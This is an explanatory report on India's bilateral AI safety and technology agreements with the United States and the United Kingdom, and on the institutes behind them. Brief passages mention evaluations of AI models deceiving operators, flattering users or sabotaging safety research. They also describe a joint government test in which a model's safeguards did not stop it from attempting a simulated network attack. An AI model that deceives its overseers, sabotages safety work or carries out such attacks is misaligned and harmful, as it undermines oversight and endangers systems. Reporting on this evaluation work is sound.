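# India's bilateral AI safety cooperation with the United States and the United Kingdom

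## Which agreements and institutions are involved?

India has made technology agreements with the United States and the United Kingdom that mention trustworthy AI, but most of the AI work under them concerns infrastructure, research and commerce. India and the United States launched the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in January 2023 and replaced it in February 2025 with Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology (TRUST). India and the United Kingdom agreed on the Technology Security Initiative (TSI) in July 2024. Each of the three countries also has a government body for AI safety, created separately from these agreements.

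### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models for risks and develops methods for measuring them. Britain set one up in November 2023 and described it as the first of its kind. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the jobs of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The argument for giving this work to the state was that AI companies ran most of the tests themselves and outsiders could not check the results. Tests that touch on national security also need knowledge that only governments hold. The institute would not regulate anyone, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or declare any model "safe".

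Model evaluation is structured testing of what an AI model can do and how it can fail or be misused. The British paper named four areas for early tests: abilities that would help an attacker, such as skill in hacking or chemistry; harms to society, including bias and manipulation; weaknesses in a model's safeguards; and behaviour that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators.

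In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before the company's deadline for making it publicly downloadable. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one exercise in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave the model initial access, told it to attack, and repeated the exercise ten times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

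The testers concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, because their network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route in. The assessment is a fair example of what two institutes can produce together, with shared tests and a result that both put their names to.

### The British institute

The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute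 would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

That last point did narrow the scope. The 2023 list of things to test had included biased outputs, and less than seven months before the Munich speech, Britain and India had promised in the TSI to work together on bias in AI.

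People disagreed about how much else had changed. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work would stay the same, and wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects" the existing focus (Kyle, 2025). A ministerial statement to the Commons left open the possibility of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The AI Now Institute was more suspicious, and in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) it saw the defence partnership as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI.

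The institute's later output mostly supports Kyle. The publications it has listed since the change include studies of chatbot flattery, voters who ask chatbots about politics, and models that might sabotage safety research, and none of the titles mentions bias.

### The American centre

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency. President Biden established it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to NBC News Clone's *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, an adapted copy of an NBC News story. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

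Five days before the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan that would have kept "safety" in the name and left the institute's responsibilities largely the same. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security for too long and that innovators would no longer face such limits.

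The same statement gives CAISI a more mixed mandate than its rhetoric suggests. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This could be awkward for India, because the office that would run joint tests with it also has instructions to argue against Indian rules that burden American companies.

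Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, interpreted the change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. This seems right about what the name signalled, but it fits the testing less well, because work on dangerous capabilities continued.

The centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reported on an executive order from President Trump that renames AI as "super intelligence". By late October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as its NIST page shows. The mandate on that page is almost word for word the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Older assessments there still use the abbreviation CAISI.

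ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The centre is still doing some work. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives its user. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI had developed with the centre. Congress may also write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced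 a bill to do so. Without such a law, a commerce secretary can reshape the centre by announcement, as Lutnick did.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

India moved to create an AI safety institute later than the United States and the United Kingdom. In December 2024 the government told the upper house of parliament that it had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the scope and operating model of a safety institute (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced the institute on 30 January 2025 (NeGD, *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model*, 2025). Two weeks later, Britain dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name.

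The IndiaAI Safety Institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme to build up India's AI industry. The government launched the mission in March 2024, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs it. The mission has separate pillars for areas such as datasets, skills and startup finance. The institute falls under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which Rajya Sabha (2025) describes as a vehicle for "Responsible AI" projects and Indian-made tools. Vaishnaw announced the institute alongside more than 18,000 graphics processors for Indian developers and a call for proposals to build Indian AI models.

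IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) set out plans for the institute to do research and development within India, on Indian datasets, with attention to the country's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity". This matters because a safety test written in English for American users may miss failures in Indian languages or social settings. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, called the approach "techno-legal" and listed eight projects. In one, the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur works on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. A second funding round invited proposals on watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection.

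The IndiaAI Safety Institute has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small central hub holds the mandate and allocates the work to partner organisations. Each partner sets up an IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell, and IndiaAI describes the cells collectively as the institute's "decentralised capacity". The call for partners opened on 9 May 2025 with a deadline of 9 June, which IndiaAI later extended to 9 July. Universities, research bodies, companies, startups, trusts and government agencies could apply if they had technical expertise in AI and suitable infrastructure.

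IndiaAI gives the institute four tasks:

- research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks
- frameworks, guidelines and protocols for AI governance that suit India
- training and awareness programmes
- preparing India for "next-generation AI systems"

That list includes benchmarks and measurement, which the British and American bodies also work on. It does not include testing particular companies' models or making agreements with their developers, so India's institute only partly fits the usual definition of an AI safety institute. More than a year after the announcement, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, still described a network of stakeholders with tools and frameworks under development.

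A British or American team that wanted an Indian partner for something like the Kimi K3 test would probably have to work with a coordinating office and one or more of its cells, because there may be no central laboratory.

### The summits

These bodies developed alongside a series of international summits. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where attending countries agreed to a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second was held in Seoul in May 2024, and the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. Axios noted that the US institute was absent from the Paris summit.

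India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*. More than 100 countries took part in its working groups, according to the Press Information Bureau. Safe and Trusted AI was one of the summit's seven themes, whereas safety had been the whole agenda at Bletchley Park.

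### What form the agreements take

The three agreements are political initiatives, not treaties, and the countries' National Security Advisers steer them. IMPRI's *India–UK Technology Security Initiative (TSI)* describes the TSI as India's second arrangement of this type, after iCET.

The TSI has the fullest published text. It was launched during the first official visit to India by David Lammy, then British foreign secretary (ABC News, *India and UK launch tech initiative*). According to the UK government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024), the two National Security Advisers set the priorities and their deputies review progress every six months. AI is the fourth of seven fields, after telecoms, critical minerals and semiconductors. MeitY and DSIT, the parent ministries of the Indian and British institutes, handle it through an existing dialogue. The factsheet names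 neither institute, and India's did not yet exist.

Nothing in the TSI text appears to be legally binding. The factsheet does not use the word "non-binding", so this conclusion rests on the document's form and wording. It has no clause on entry into force, disputes or withdrawal, it describes the initiative as "a strong signal of intent", and many of its verbs are tentative, such as "explore" and "seek". The six-monthly review is about the firmest commitment in it, and it only commits the two sides to a meeting. The two prime ministers reaffirmed the TSI in the UK government's *India-UK joint statement* (2025), which added political weight but did not change its legal status.

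The American agreements are looser still in one respect, since a change of president was enough to replace iCET with TRUST. Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced TRUST in a joint statement during Modi's visit to Washington on 13 February 2025. *US - India TRUST Initiative*, a page from the Indian government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, describes TRUST as the "evolved form" of iCET, with a plan for AI infrastructure at its centre. The page dates iCET to 2022, but the White House fact sheet on the launch, cited in ISAS (2024), is from 31 January 2023.

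Anything enforceable therefore has to come from a ministry's budget, a research grant, a contract or an export licence. A promise in one of the bilateral texts is weak evidence that work followed.

| Date | Agreement | Countries | Form | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | iCET | India, United States | Political initiative, with a White House fact sheet | TRUST replaced it in February 2025 |
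| July 2024 | TSI | India, United Kingdom | Political initiative, with a government factsheet | Both prime ministers reaffirmed it in October 2025 |
| February 2025 | TRUST | India, United States | Leaders' joint statement | First milestones for AI infrastructure due by the end of 2025 |

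## What have India and the United States agreed on AI safety?

India and the United States have agreed on very little about AI safety. Their clearest promise is a line from the launch of iCET in 2023 about common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. President Trump and Prime Minister Modi left that line out when they launched TRUST in 2025, and made AI infrastructure the main item. In the documents the two countries have signed since then, "security" mostly means keeping chips, software and supply routes out of hostile hands, not testing how AI models behave.

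### The promise in iCET

The National Security Advisers of India and the United States, Ajit Doval and Jake Sullivan, launched iCET in January 2023. According to a White House fact sheet issued at the launch, the two governments would coordinate on "common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI", which would be based on consensus among many stakeholders and fit democratic values. The White House also promised to lower barriers to exporting American supercomputing technology to India.

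A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. If two countries share one, each can interpret the other's test results, so this line could have led to the kind of work AI safety institutes do. But it didn't specify a ministry, deadline or first project, and neither country yet had a safety institute to take it up.

iCET seems to have produced little on AI. Chaudhuri (2025), in *What is the India–United States TRUST Initiative?*, judged that it had done best in semiconductors, defence, space and setting up a formal dialogue on export controls, and less well in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. Chaudhuri, who was director of the think tank Carnegie India, reported a "clear realization on both sides" that dialogue on AI was largely absent in the Biden years. The essay draws on conversations with officials, industry leaders and other experts in early 2025.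 The American officials worked for a new administration with an interest in outdoing the old one, but the Indians apparently agreed that dialogue had been lacking.

Just before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration also announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of export rules for advanced chips. It put India in a second tier of countries, which could import only a limited amount of computing power unless it was housed in "trusted and secure environments". Chaudhuri compared iCET to a business-class corridor and the new rules to a seat at the back of coach. The rules were global and aimed mainly at China, and India's supporters in the White House had lost the argument over how to treat India.

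### AI in the TRUST statement

Trump and Modi launched TRUST three weeks into Trump's second term. Their joint statement, reprinted in India Shipping News' *US-India Joint Leaders Statement*, covers defence, trade and energy before technology. TRUST is meant to promote the application of critical technologies, including AI, while encouraging "verified technology vendors" and protecting sensitive technologies.

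One sentence in the statement comes close to addressing AI safety. In it, the two leaders promised to cooperate on data centres, processors, AI models and applications, and to address "the protections and controls necessary to protect these technologies". These are presumably measures against smuggling and unauthorised transfer of the technology rather than safety measures. That reading would fit a later paragraph on export controls and "technology security". In the same sentence, the leaders promised to reduce regulation.

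The words "trustworthy" and "benchmarks" do not occur in the technology section. "Safety" occurs once, about human spaceflight.

The statement's other AI provisions do not cover testing. The US National Science Foundation and India's Anusandhan National Research Foundation were to start a research partnership on emerging technologies, building on joint work in fields such as machine learning. This partnership could fund a project on AI safety, but the two leaders did not ask for one in the statement. They also welcomed a partnership between the American defence company Anduril and India's Mahindra Group to develop maritime systems and AI-enabled defences against drones.

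The main difference between the two initiatives is that iCET was meant to make AI systems trustworthy, while TRUST focuses on vendors and their supply chains. Under iCET, someone would have to measure whether a system was trustworthy. Under TRUST, an approved supplier can still sell a model that gives dangerous answers or fails in Hindi, and checking the supplier would not reveal these problems.

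TRUST also went further than iCET by adding areas such as critical minerals, biotechnology, energy and space, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, and by setting deadlines. Chaudhuri counted five uses of "this year" in the leaders' statement and quoted an Indian official who thought that "the Trump team went much further than we expected". Negotiators from both sides told Chaudhuri that the AI section was one of the easier parts to agree on. That may be because it called for investment, which both governments wanted, and did not address how to regulate or test AI.

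### The AI infrastructure roadmap

The "central pillar" of TRUST is a US–India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure, which the leaders promised to produce with private companies by the end of 2025. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025), in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, summarised its aims:

- speeding up the construction of US-origin AI infrastructure in India, through market access, partnerships and investment
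- removing obstacles to financing, building, powering and connecting that infrastructure
- supporting new AI models and applications

"US-origin" matters here, because the roadmap is partly a plan for selling American equipment.

Carnegie India held a meeting on the roadmap in April 2025 with officials from both countries, as well as companies, lawyers, civil society and other experts. Participants complained most about export controls. An executive from an American chip company expected India to exceed its cap of 50,000 graphics processors soon. The cap would be roughly 17,000 for newer, more powerful chips, fewer than the IndiaAI Mission alone had already announced. Another rule capped the share of data centres in a single country at 7%, which could have held back American cloud companies in India. Participants still thought the rules had a sound purpose in trying to stop chip trafficking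 and keep adversaries from training AI models. They wanted the limits to reflect a country's population, AI use and "friendliness" to the United States.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. This addressed the complaint at the top of Carnegie India's list, although the US government could still control chip exports by other means.

Indian data centres also need cheap and reliable power, and participants described poor distribution and limits on the use of green energy. Some suggested small nuclear reactors, but these would take six or seven years. The recommendations were more practical: special zones with stable transmission, American natural gas, more Indian-made transformers, a single office for permits, and easier loans from public banks.

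Two of the meeting's ideas do bear on AI safety. Participants saw it as a governance lapse that developers explain so little about their training data. They suggested a certification system that would judge whether an AI system is fair, or fit for a given use, rather than forced disclosure, which could expose trade secrets. Such certification would be a form of model evaluation, but Chaudhuri and Mohanty gave it one sentence, did not propose who would run it, and did not mention the new IndiaAI Safety Institute.

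The other idea concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Many Indian developers build on them, and participants wanted a joint statement supporting American ones, free of export controls. They hoped this would draw developers to "trusted" open-weight models and away from "untrusted but accessible" ones. In the meeting's summary, which models count as trusted seems to depend on their country of origin. A joint testing programme could have provided evidence instead, as Britain and the United States tried to do for one Chinese model, Kimi K3, in 2026.

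The roadmap does not appear to have been delivered. On its page about TRUST, the Indian government says milestones "were expected by end 2025", but it lists none and links to no finished document. News reports on the India–US technology talks of June 2026 and on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks about India that September do not mention the roadmap. The two governments may have finished it without publishing it, but an unpublished plan would be of little use to the private investors it was meant for.

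Trade probably got in the way. Chaudhuri warned in April 2025 that the whole joint statement depended heavily on a trade agreement, which the leaders had promised to start concluding by that autumn. Insiders said that trade and India's nuclear liability law would "ultimately shade all else". In August the United States raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50%, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil, and the autumn deadline passed without a deal. Officials had also hoped to have the roadmap ready when Trump visited India for a summit of the Quad, which also includes Japan and Australia, but the summit did not take place in 2025. These events fit Chaudhuri's warning, though they don't prove that the tariff dispute delayed the AI work.

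### Infrastructure first, or safety dropped?

There is a reasonable case for starting with infrastructure. Chaudhuri and Mohanty reported that the Indian government wants AI to spread to support social and economic development, and that the main Indian worry was that export rules would stop companies from building data centres or developing models in India. A country that cannot get enough processors has little reason to make shared benchmarks its first request. Indian researchers would also need computing power to test large models themselves, although this argument did not come up at the Carnegie India meeting.

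The American reasons are more competitive. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said at the Hudson Institute in January 2026 that the United States had to win on innovation, market share and supply chains. Winning market share meant making American-led systems "the global default". India is an obvious place to try this because it has a large population and many developers.

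The argument that safety was dropped relies mainly on comparing the texts of the two initiatives. The earlier one included a promise about trustworthy AI, but its replacement, TRUST, did not. The change came in the same year that the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. Carvao criticised the renaming as a turn towards speed and competitiveness, a description that also fits TRUST quite well.

TRUST dropped the written commitment to AI safety, but if Chaudhuri is right about the Biden years, India and the United States had done almost no work on it. Officials could still have cited the commitment later, once India had a safety institute and someone wanted to pay for joint tests. Its removal may turn out to be a real loss, because companies that build data centres and sign contracts in the meantime will do so without any shared standard, and adding one afterwards is usually harder.

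### Pax Silica and the talks of 2026

In 2026, much of the AI diplomacy between the two countries moved to Pax Silica, the US-led group on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Helberg launched the group in December 2025 without India, and NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* called India's absence notable. A month later, Sergio Gor, the US ambassador to India, announced that India would be invited in February to become a full member, according to IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. India joined around the time of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

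In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity". Of everything India has agreed with the United States since iCET, this is the closest to iCET's language, but it is weaker because under iCET the two countries had promised to work on measuring trustworthiness, not just recognised its importance. The declaration also refers to "trusted technology", which again seems to be about suppliers.

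The group held its second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reported that India and the other countries present signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity. Helberg said the statement endorsed "pro-growth and pro-innovation" regulation. The 35 countries in the headline are probably those that signed this statement, because Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* counted 24 signatories to the Pax Silica Declaration after the summit.

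S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, met Helberg in Washington at about the same time. Krishnan could have raised AI testing, since the IndiaAI Safety Institute falls under MeitY. But their ministries are not natural partners on testing, because Helberg works for the State Department and the American testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department. The Indian embassy's social media post about the meeting, quoted in IANS's *India, US discuss deeper cooperation in semiconductors, AI and critical minerals* (2026), mentions supply chains, semiconductor manufacturing, AI adoption and critical minerals. The post is not a full record of the meeting, but it shows what the Indian side wanted to publicise.

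IANS's *US sees India as 'extraordinary' AI partner, says Howard Lutnick* (2026) quoted the US commerce secretary saying that the two countries were trying to "build that AI stack together". He was speaking in September, after a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. A stack is the set of layers behind an AI service, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Lutnick said that "the frontier models are clearly American models" and that other countries could develop national champions in other layers. His remarks were a missed opportunity, because his department houses the American testing centre, which already has agreements with developers. If Indian hospitals, banks and ministries are going to run on American models, India has a strong interest in how those models perform in Indian languages and conditions.

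The G20 ministers also adopted the Carolina principles, which encourage governments to fund basic research and support "trusted adoption" of new technologies. Under the principles, governments should apply existing sector rules where they can and keep new regulation for new problems. India agreed to the principles as a G20 member, so they are not a bilateral commitment. But they resemble the June statement, and together the two documents suggest that India and the United States agree more easily on restraint in regulation than on standards. Restraint and standards are compatible in principle, because the American centre's agreements with AI companies are voluntary and a joint test would not need a new law.

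The most concrete result with the TRUST name is a research fellowship. Gor launched the TRUST Fellowship in Bengaluru in early September 2026, according to Prokerala's *US Ambassador Sergio Gor launches TRUST Fellowship for collaboration on critical technologies* (2026). It pays American postdoctoral researchers and early-career academics to work with Indian institutions for 12 months on joint projects in AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology. The partners are the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Indian Institute of Science and the Manipal Academy of Higher Education.

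Two Indian business figures support the programme: Kris Gopalakrishnan, through Pratithi Investments, and Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, through a family philanthropy. The launch announcement did not mention AI safety as a theme, but a fellow could presumably choose it. The programme was due to begin that month, but the announcement did not include fellows' names or the number of places, so it is not evidence that any research has started.

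Gor wrote about TRUST again a few days later in a post on X. The post was mainly about undersea cables, according to *क्या है ट्रस्ट?* ("What is TRUST?", 2026) in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. The two countries want to protect the cable network and make India a global hub for it, as part of wider cooperation on AI, chips, quantum computing and data centres. Seventeen months earlier, participants at the Carnegie India meeting had raised cable damage as a risk to data centres, so at least one topic from that meeting was still under discussion.

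### What "security" means in the San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 India, the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a Pax Silica meeting. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), a news agency report based on a State Department release, lists five working groups that the signatories proposed. Their subjects are:

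- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- security and resilience

The State Department calls the last of these "SI security and resilience", in line with Trump's order to rename AI "super intelligence". IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) calls it "AI security and resilience". Readers who see that name could easily mistake it for a joint version of the British AI Security Institute.

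The declaration uses "security" in another sense, to mean protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities, which hostile actors could steal or buy to gain military, intelligence or economic power. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms, which could be disrupted, come under hostile control or expose data. Helberg's explanation to the Financial Times, as Open Magazine relayed it, was also about supply. He said the design of a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries.

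The British institute tests the capabilities of AI models, while the San Francisco Declaration deals with outside threats to the AI industry. The two overlap because "software" and "knowledge" would presumably include the weights of an advanced model, the numbers that store what it has learned. A thief who copied the weights could remove the model's safeguards and use it for anything, so protecting them is part of AI safety as well as economic security. A working group could start with protecting weights and move on to joint tests of whether a stolen or downloaded model is dangerous. But such tests would extend the group's subject, and nothing in the published accounts of the declaration calls for them.

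The groups were still proposals when the countries signed. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) pointed out that the declaration leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments and what money the United States has committed. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, but the outlet could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate project of up to $50 million would use AI to help check cargo, starting in Panama.

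## What have India and the United Kingdom agreed, and what has been delivered?

India and the United Kingdom have promised more on AI safety, and in more detail, than India and the United States have. The UK-India Technology Security Initiative (TSI) includes plans for a joint centre for responsible AI and several measures against bias. The two prime ministers announced the centre in October 2025, but there is no public record of its location, cost or output. There is also no public evidence that most of the bias measures have been carried out. In 2026 the two governments shifted the initiative's focus towards business, and the closest they have come to joint AI testing is a trial between two private companies.

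### The AI section of the TSI

In the AI section of its factsheet on the TSI, the UK government gave the general aim as "safe, responsible, human-centric and trustworthy AI" and said the two countries would also strengthen "interoperability" between their AI governance frameworks. This presumably means that a company could satisfy both countries' authorities with much of the same evidence, even if the rules differed.

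India and the United Kingdom promised to work together more closely in the G20, the United Nations and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international group that India chaired in 2024. They also promised to set up a mechanism for exchanging policy on uses of AI, and to share knowledge about machine learning models and data governance.

The promises on bias are the most specific. An AI system is biased if its errors or unfair results fall more heavily on some groups than on others. To help researchers, officials and companies learn to detect and reduce bias, India and Britain promised joint bias detection challenges, a platform for developing and testing fixes, and a conference. The platform was the part of the TSI most like the work of an AI safety institute, because testing models for bias is a form of model evaluation.

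The proposed Centre for Responsible AI would bring together British and Indian experts from universities and industry. The wording was cautious: the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Indian Institute of Science and the universities of Southampton and Oxford were already doing some work that would lead to recommendations, and these would provide "building blocks" for a centre.

A group of experts was also to write a report on where the two countries should work together. The report was to cover the development and application of AI, so it might have contained little about safety even if it was finished. The remaining items were trade missions, research partnerships, and cooperation between Indian institutions and British centres such as the Alan Turing Institute.

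MeitY and DSIT were to carry all of this out. The AI section welcomes the results of the Bletchley Park summit but does not mention a safety institute. The governments also had a channel outside the two ministries' dialogue. *The UK and India sign a new Technology Security Initiative*, published by the British technology trade association techUK, mentions two UK–India Responsible AI Working Groups that had already taken place.

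A week after the launch, Nachiappan and Tanwar compared the TSI with iCET in *Exploring New Frontiers* and thought the British agreement put more weight on coordinating global technology standards and norms. That is true of the agreements as written, but neither initiative appears to have produced a shared standard for AI.

### What happened to the promises

| Promise in July 2024 | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
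|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI and interoperable governance frameworks | Business groups still described the two countries' approaches as divergent in July 2025 | No public record of a joint framework |
| Closer work in the G20, GPAI and UN | A British minister suggested in December 2026 that the two countries lead on AI standards in the G20 | Suggested, with no public joint text |
| Mechanism for policy exchange | A working group on responsible AI, older than the TSI | Existed in July 2025, with no public output |
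| Trade missions | A British AI and semiconductor delegation went to India in November 2024 | Delivered |
| Joint bias detection challenges | None | No public record |
| Platform for testing fixes for bias | Business groups were still asking for it in July 2025 | No public record |
| Conference on AI bias | A conference on AI in Bengaluru in February 2025 | Announced as done, apparently on a broader subject |
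| New research partnerships | A British minister mentioned "several" joint projects in April 2026 | Announced as done, but no project named |
| Joint Centre for Responsible AI | The prime ministers announced a "Joint Centre for AI" in October 2025 | Announced as done, with no public host, budget or outputs |
| Expert report | None | No public record |

The record of the Bengaluru conference comes from a British government statement issued on 24 July 2025, the TSI's first anniversary. The Tribune's *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative* (2025), a news agency report, quotes and summarises the statement. The government called the event the first UK–India Conference on AI and said it had "advanced responsible AI development". There seems to be no public agenda, speaker list or proceedings, so it is impossible to tell how much time participants spent on bias.

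The anniversary statement gave funding figures for other technologies but not for AI. It listed £7 million for a joint telecoms research programme and £1.8 million for the second phase of a project that tracks critical minerals.

In the same month, techUK and the Confederation of Indian Industry published a joint paper on the TSI. techUK's *Securing the Future* (2025) noted the promise of a bias platform and added, "We would welcome this being implemented". techUK had said in 2024 that it would follow the TSI's projects closely, so it would probably have known if the platform existed. The bias challenges and the expert report do not appear in the news report of the anniversary statement, the prime ministers' joint statement of October 2025 or the minister's account to Parliament in April 2026. Governments usually mention such projects when they finish them, so the omission suggests that these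 were not complete.

A change in British policy may have contributed. The UK AI Security Institute stopped working on bias in February 2025, the month of the Bengaluru conference, so the platform lost its most obvious source of British technical help. Under the TSI, however, DSIT as a whole was responsible for the job, and seven months had already passed before the institute made this change.

After the delegation of November 2024, British ministers took 18 businesses and 13 universities to the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. These trade missions were easier to deliver than a testing platform because a mission lasts a few days, while a platform needs staff, data and money for years.

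### The India–UK Joint Centre for AI

By the TSI's first anniversary, its proposed centre no longer had "responsible" in its name. Prime ministers Narendra Modi and Keir Starmer met in London that day and endorsed a ten-year plan for the whole relationship, which the UK government's *India-UK Vision 2035* (2025) summarises. The plan's full text, on the Indian prime minister's website, PMINDIA, includes a "UK-India joint centre for AI" to promote "trusted real world AI innovations and widespread adoption", along with open-source tools that businesses in both countries could use.

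The emphasis on "adoption" was new. It would mainly mean getting more people to use AI, whereas a centre for responsible AI would mainly work on how to build and use the technology properly. One centre can do both, but promoting adoption brings in more companies, and its progress is easier to measure.

The defence and security section of Vision 2035 also mentions a partnership on "secure development of emerging technologies". This could cover AI, but the two governments did not attach a project to it.

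On 9 October 2025, during Starmer's visit to Mumbai, the two leaders "expressed happiness at the establishment" of the centre. In the joint statement, the UK government described the centre's work as "advancing responsible and trustworthy AI" in health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology. This description brought back the word "responsible". The Indian government's list of results from the visit, also on PMINDIA, mentions the centre in one line, without details.

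The leaders also announced a telecoms centre, the India–UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre, which is documented in more detail. *New initiatives launched during Prime Minister visit to India*, from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, gives its budget as an initial £24 million over four years and says it is run by DSIT, India's Department of Telecommunications and two parts of UKRI. UKRI's account of the visit does not mention the AI centre. The UK government's *India UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre* (2025), published the next day, also lists BT, Ericsson and Nokia as industry partners in the telecoms centre.

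The £24 million is for the telecoms centre, not the AI centre. The two are easy to confuse because the joint statement describes them next to each other and the telecoms centre also works on AI. Neither government has published a budget for the AI centre.

The fullest official description of the AI centre's work came six months later, on 28 April 2026, when British MPs debated the TSI in Westminster Hall, where members debate without voting. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied for the government. According to Parallel Parliament's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative Debate*, he said the two countries had "already delivered several joint AI innovation projects" through the centre, in areas such as healthcare, climate, energy, agriculture and finance. He said the centre would also help other TSI sectors, including telecoms, with "the safe adoption of AI".

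Narayan did not name a project, a partner or a sum. He gave such details elsewhere in the speech, including a £10 million investment in British cities by Linkfields, an AI company from Hyderabad, and 200 jobs at a new centre in London and an office in Leeds run by Mastek, from Mumbai. The areas of work no longer included engineering biology, but now included energy and agriculture.

A minister's statement to Parliament is reasonable evidence that some projects exist, but it does not show that any of them concern safety. Nobody outside the two governments can check without the projects' names. The centre may be a label for work spread across several universities, with no building or director of its own, which would explain why the record is so thin. The four institutions mentioned in 2024 would be natural hosts, but there is no public confirmation that any of them became one.

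### The turn towards business in 2026

Narayan also told MPs that Britain's National Security Adviser had been in Delhi the week before to discuss the TSI. The two sides had agreed that its next phase "must prioritise business engagement and growth". The National Security Advisers set the TSI's priorities, so this agreement will probably guide which projects officials in both countries put forward.

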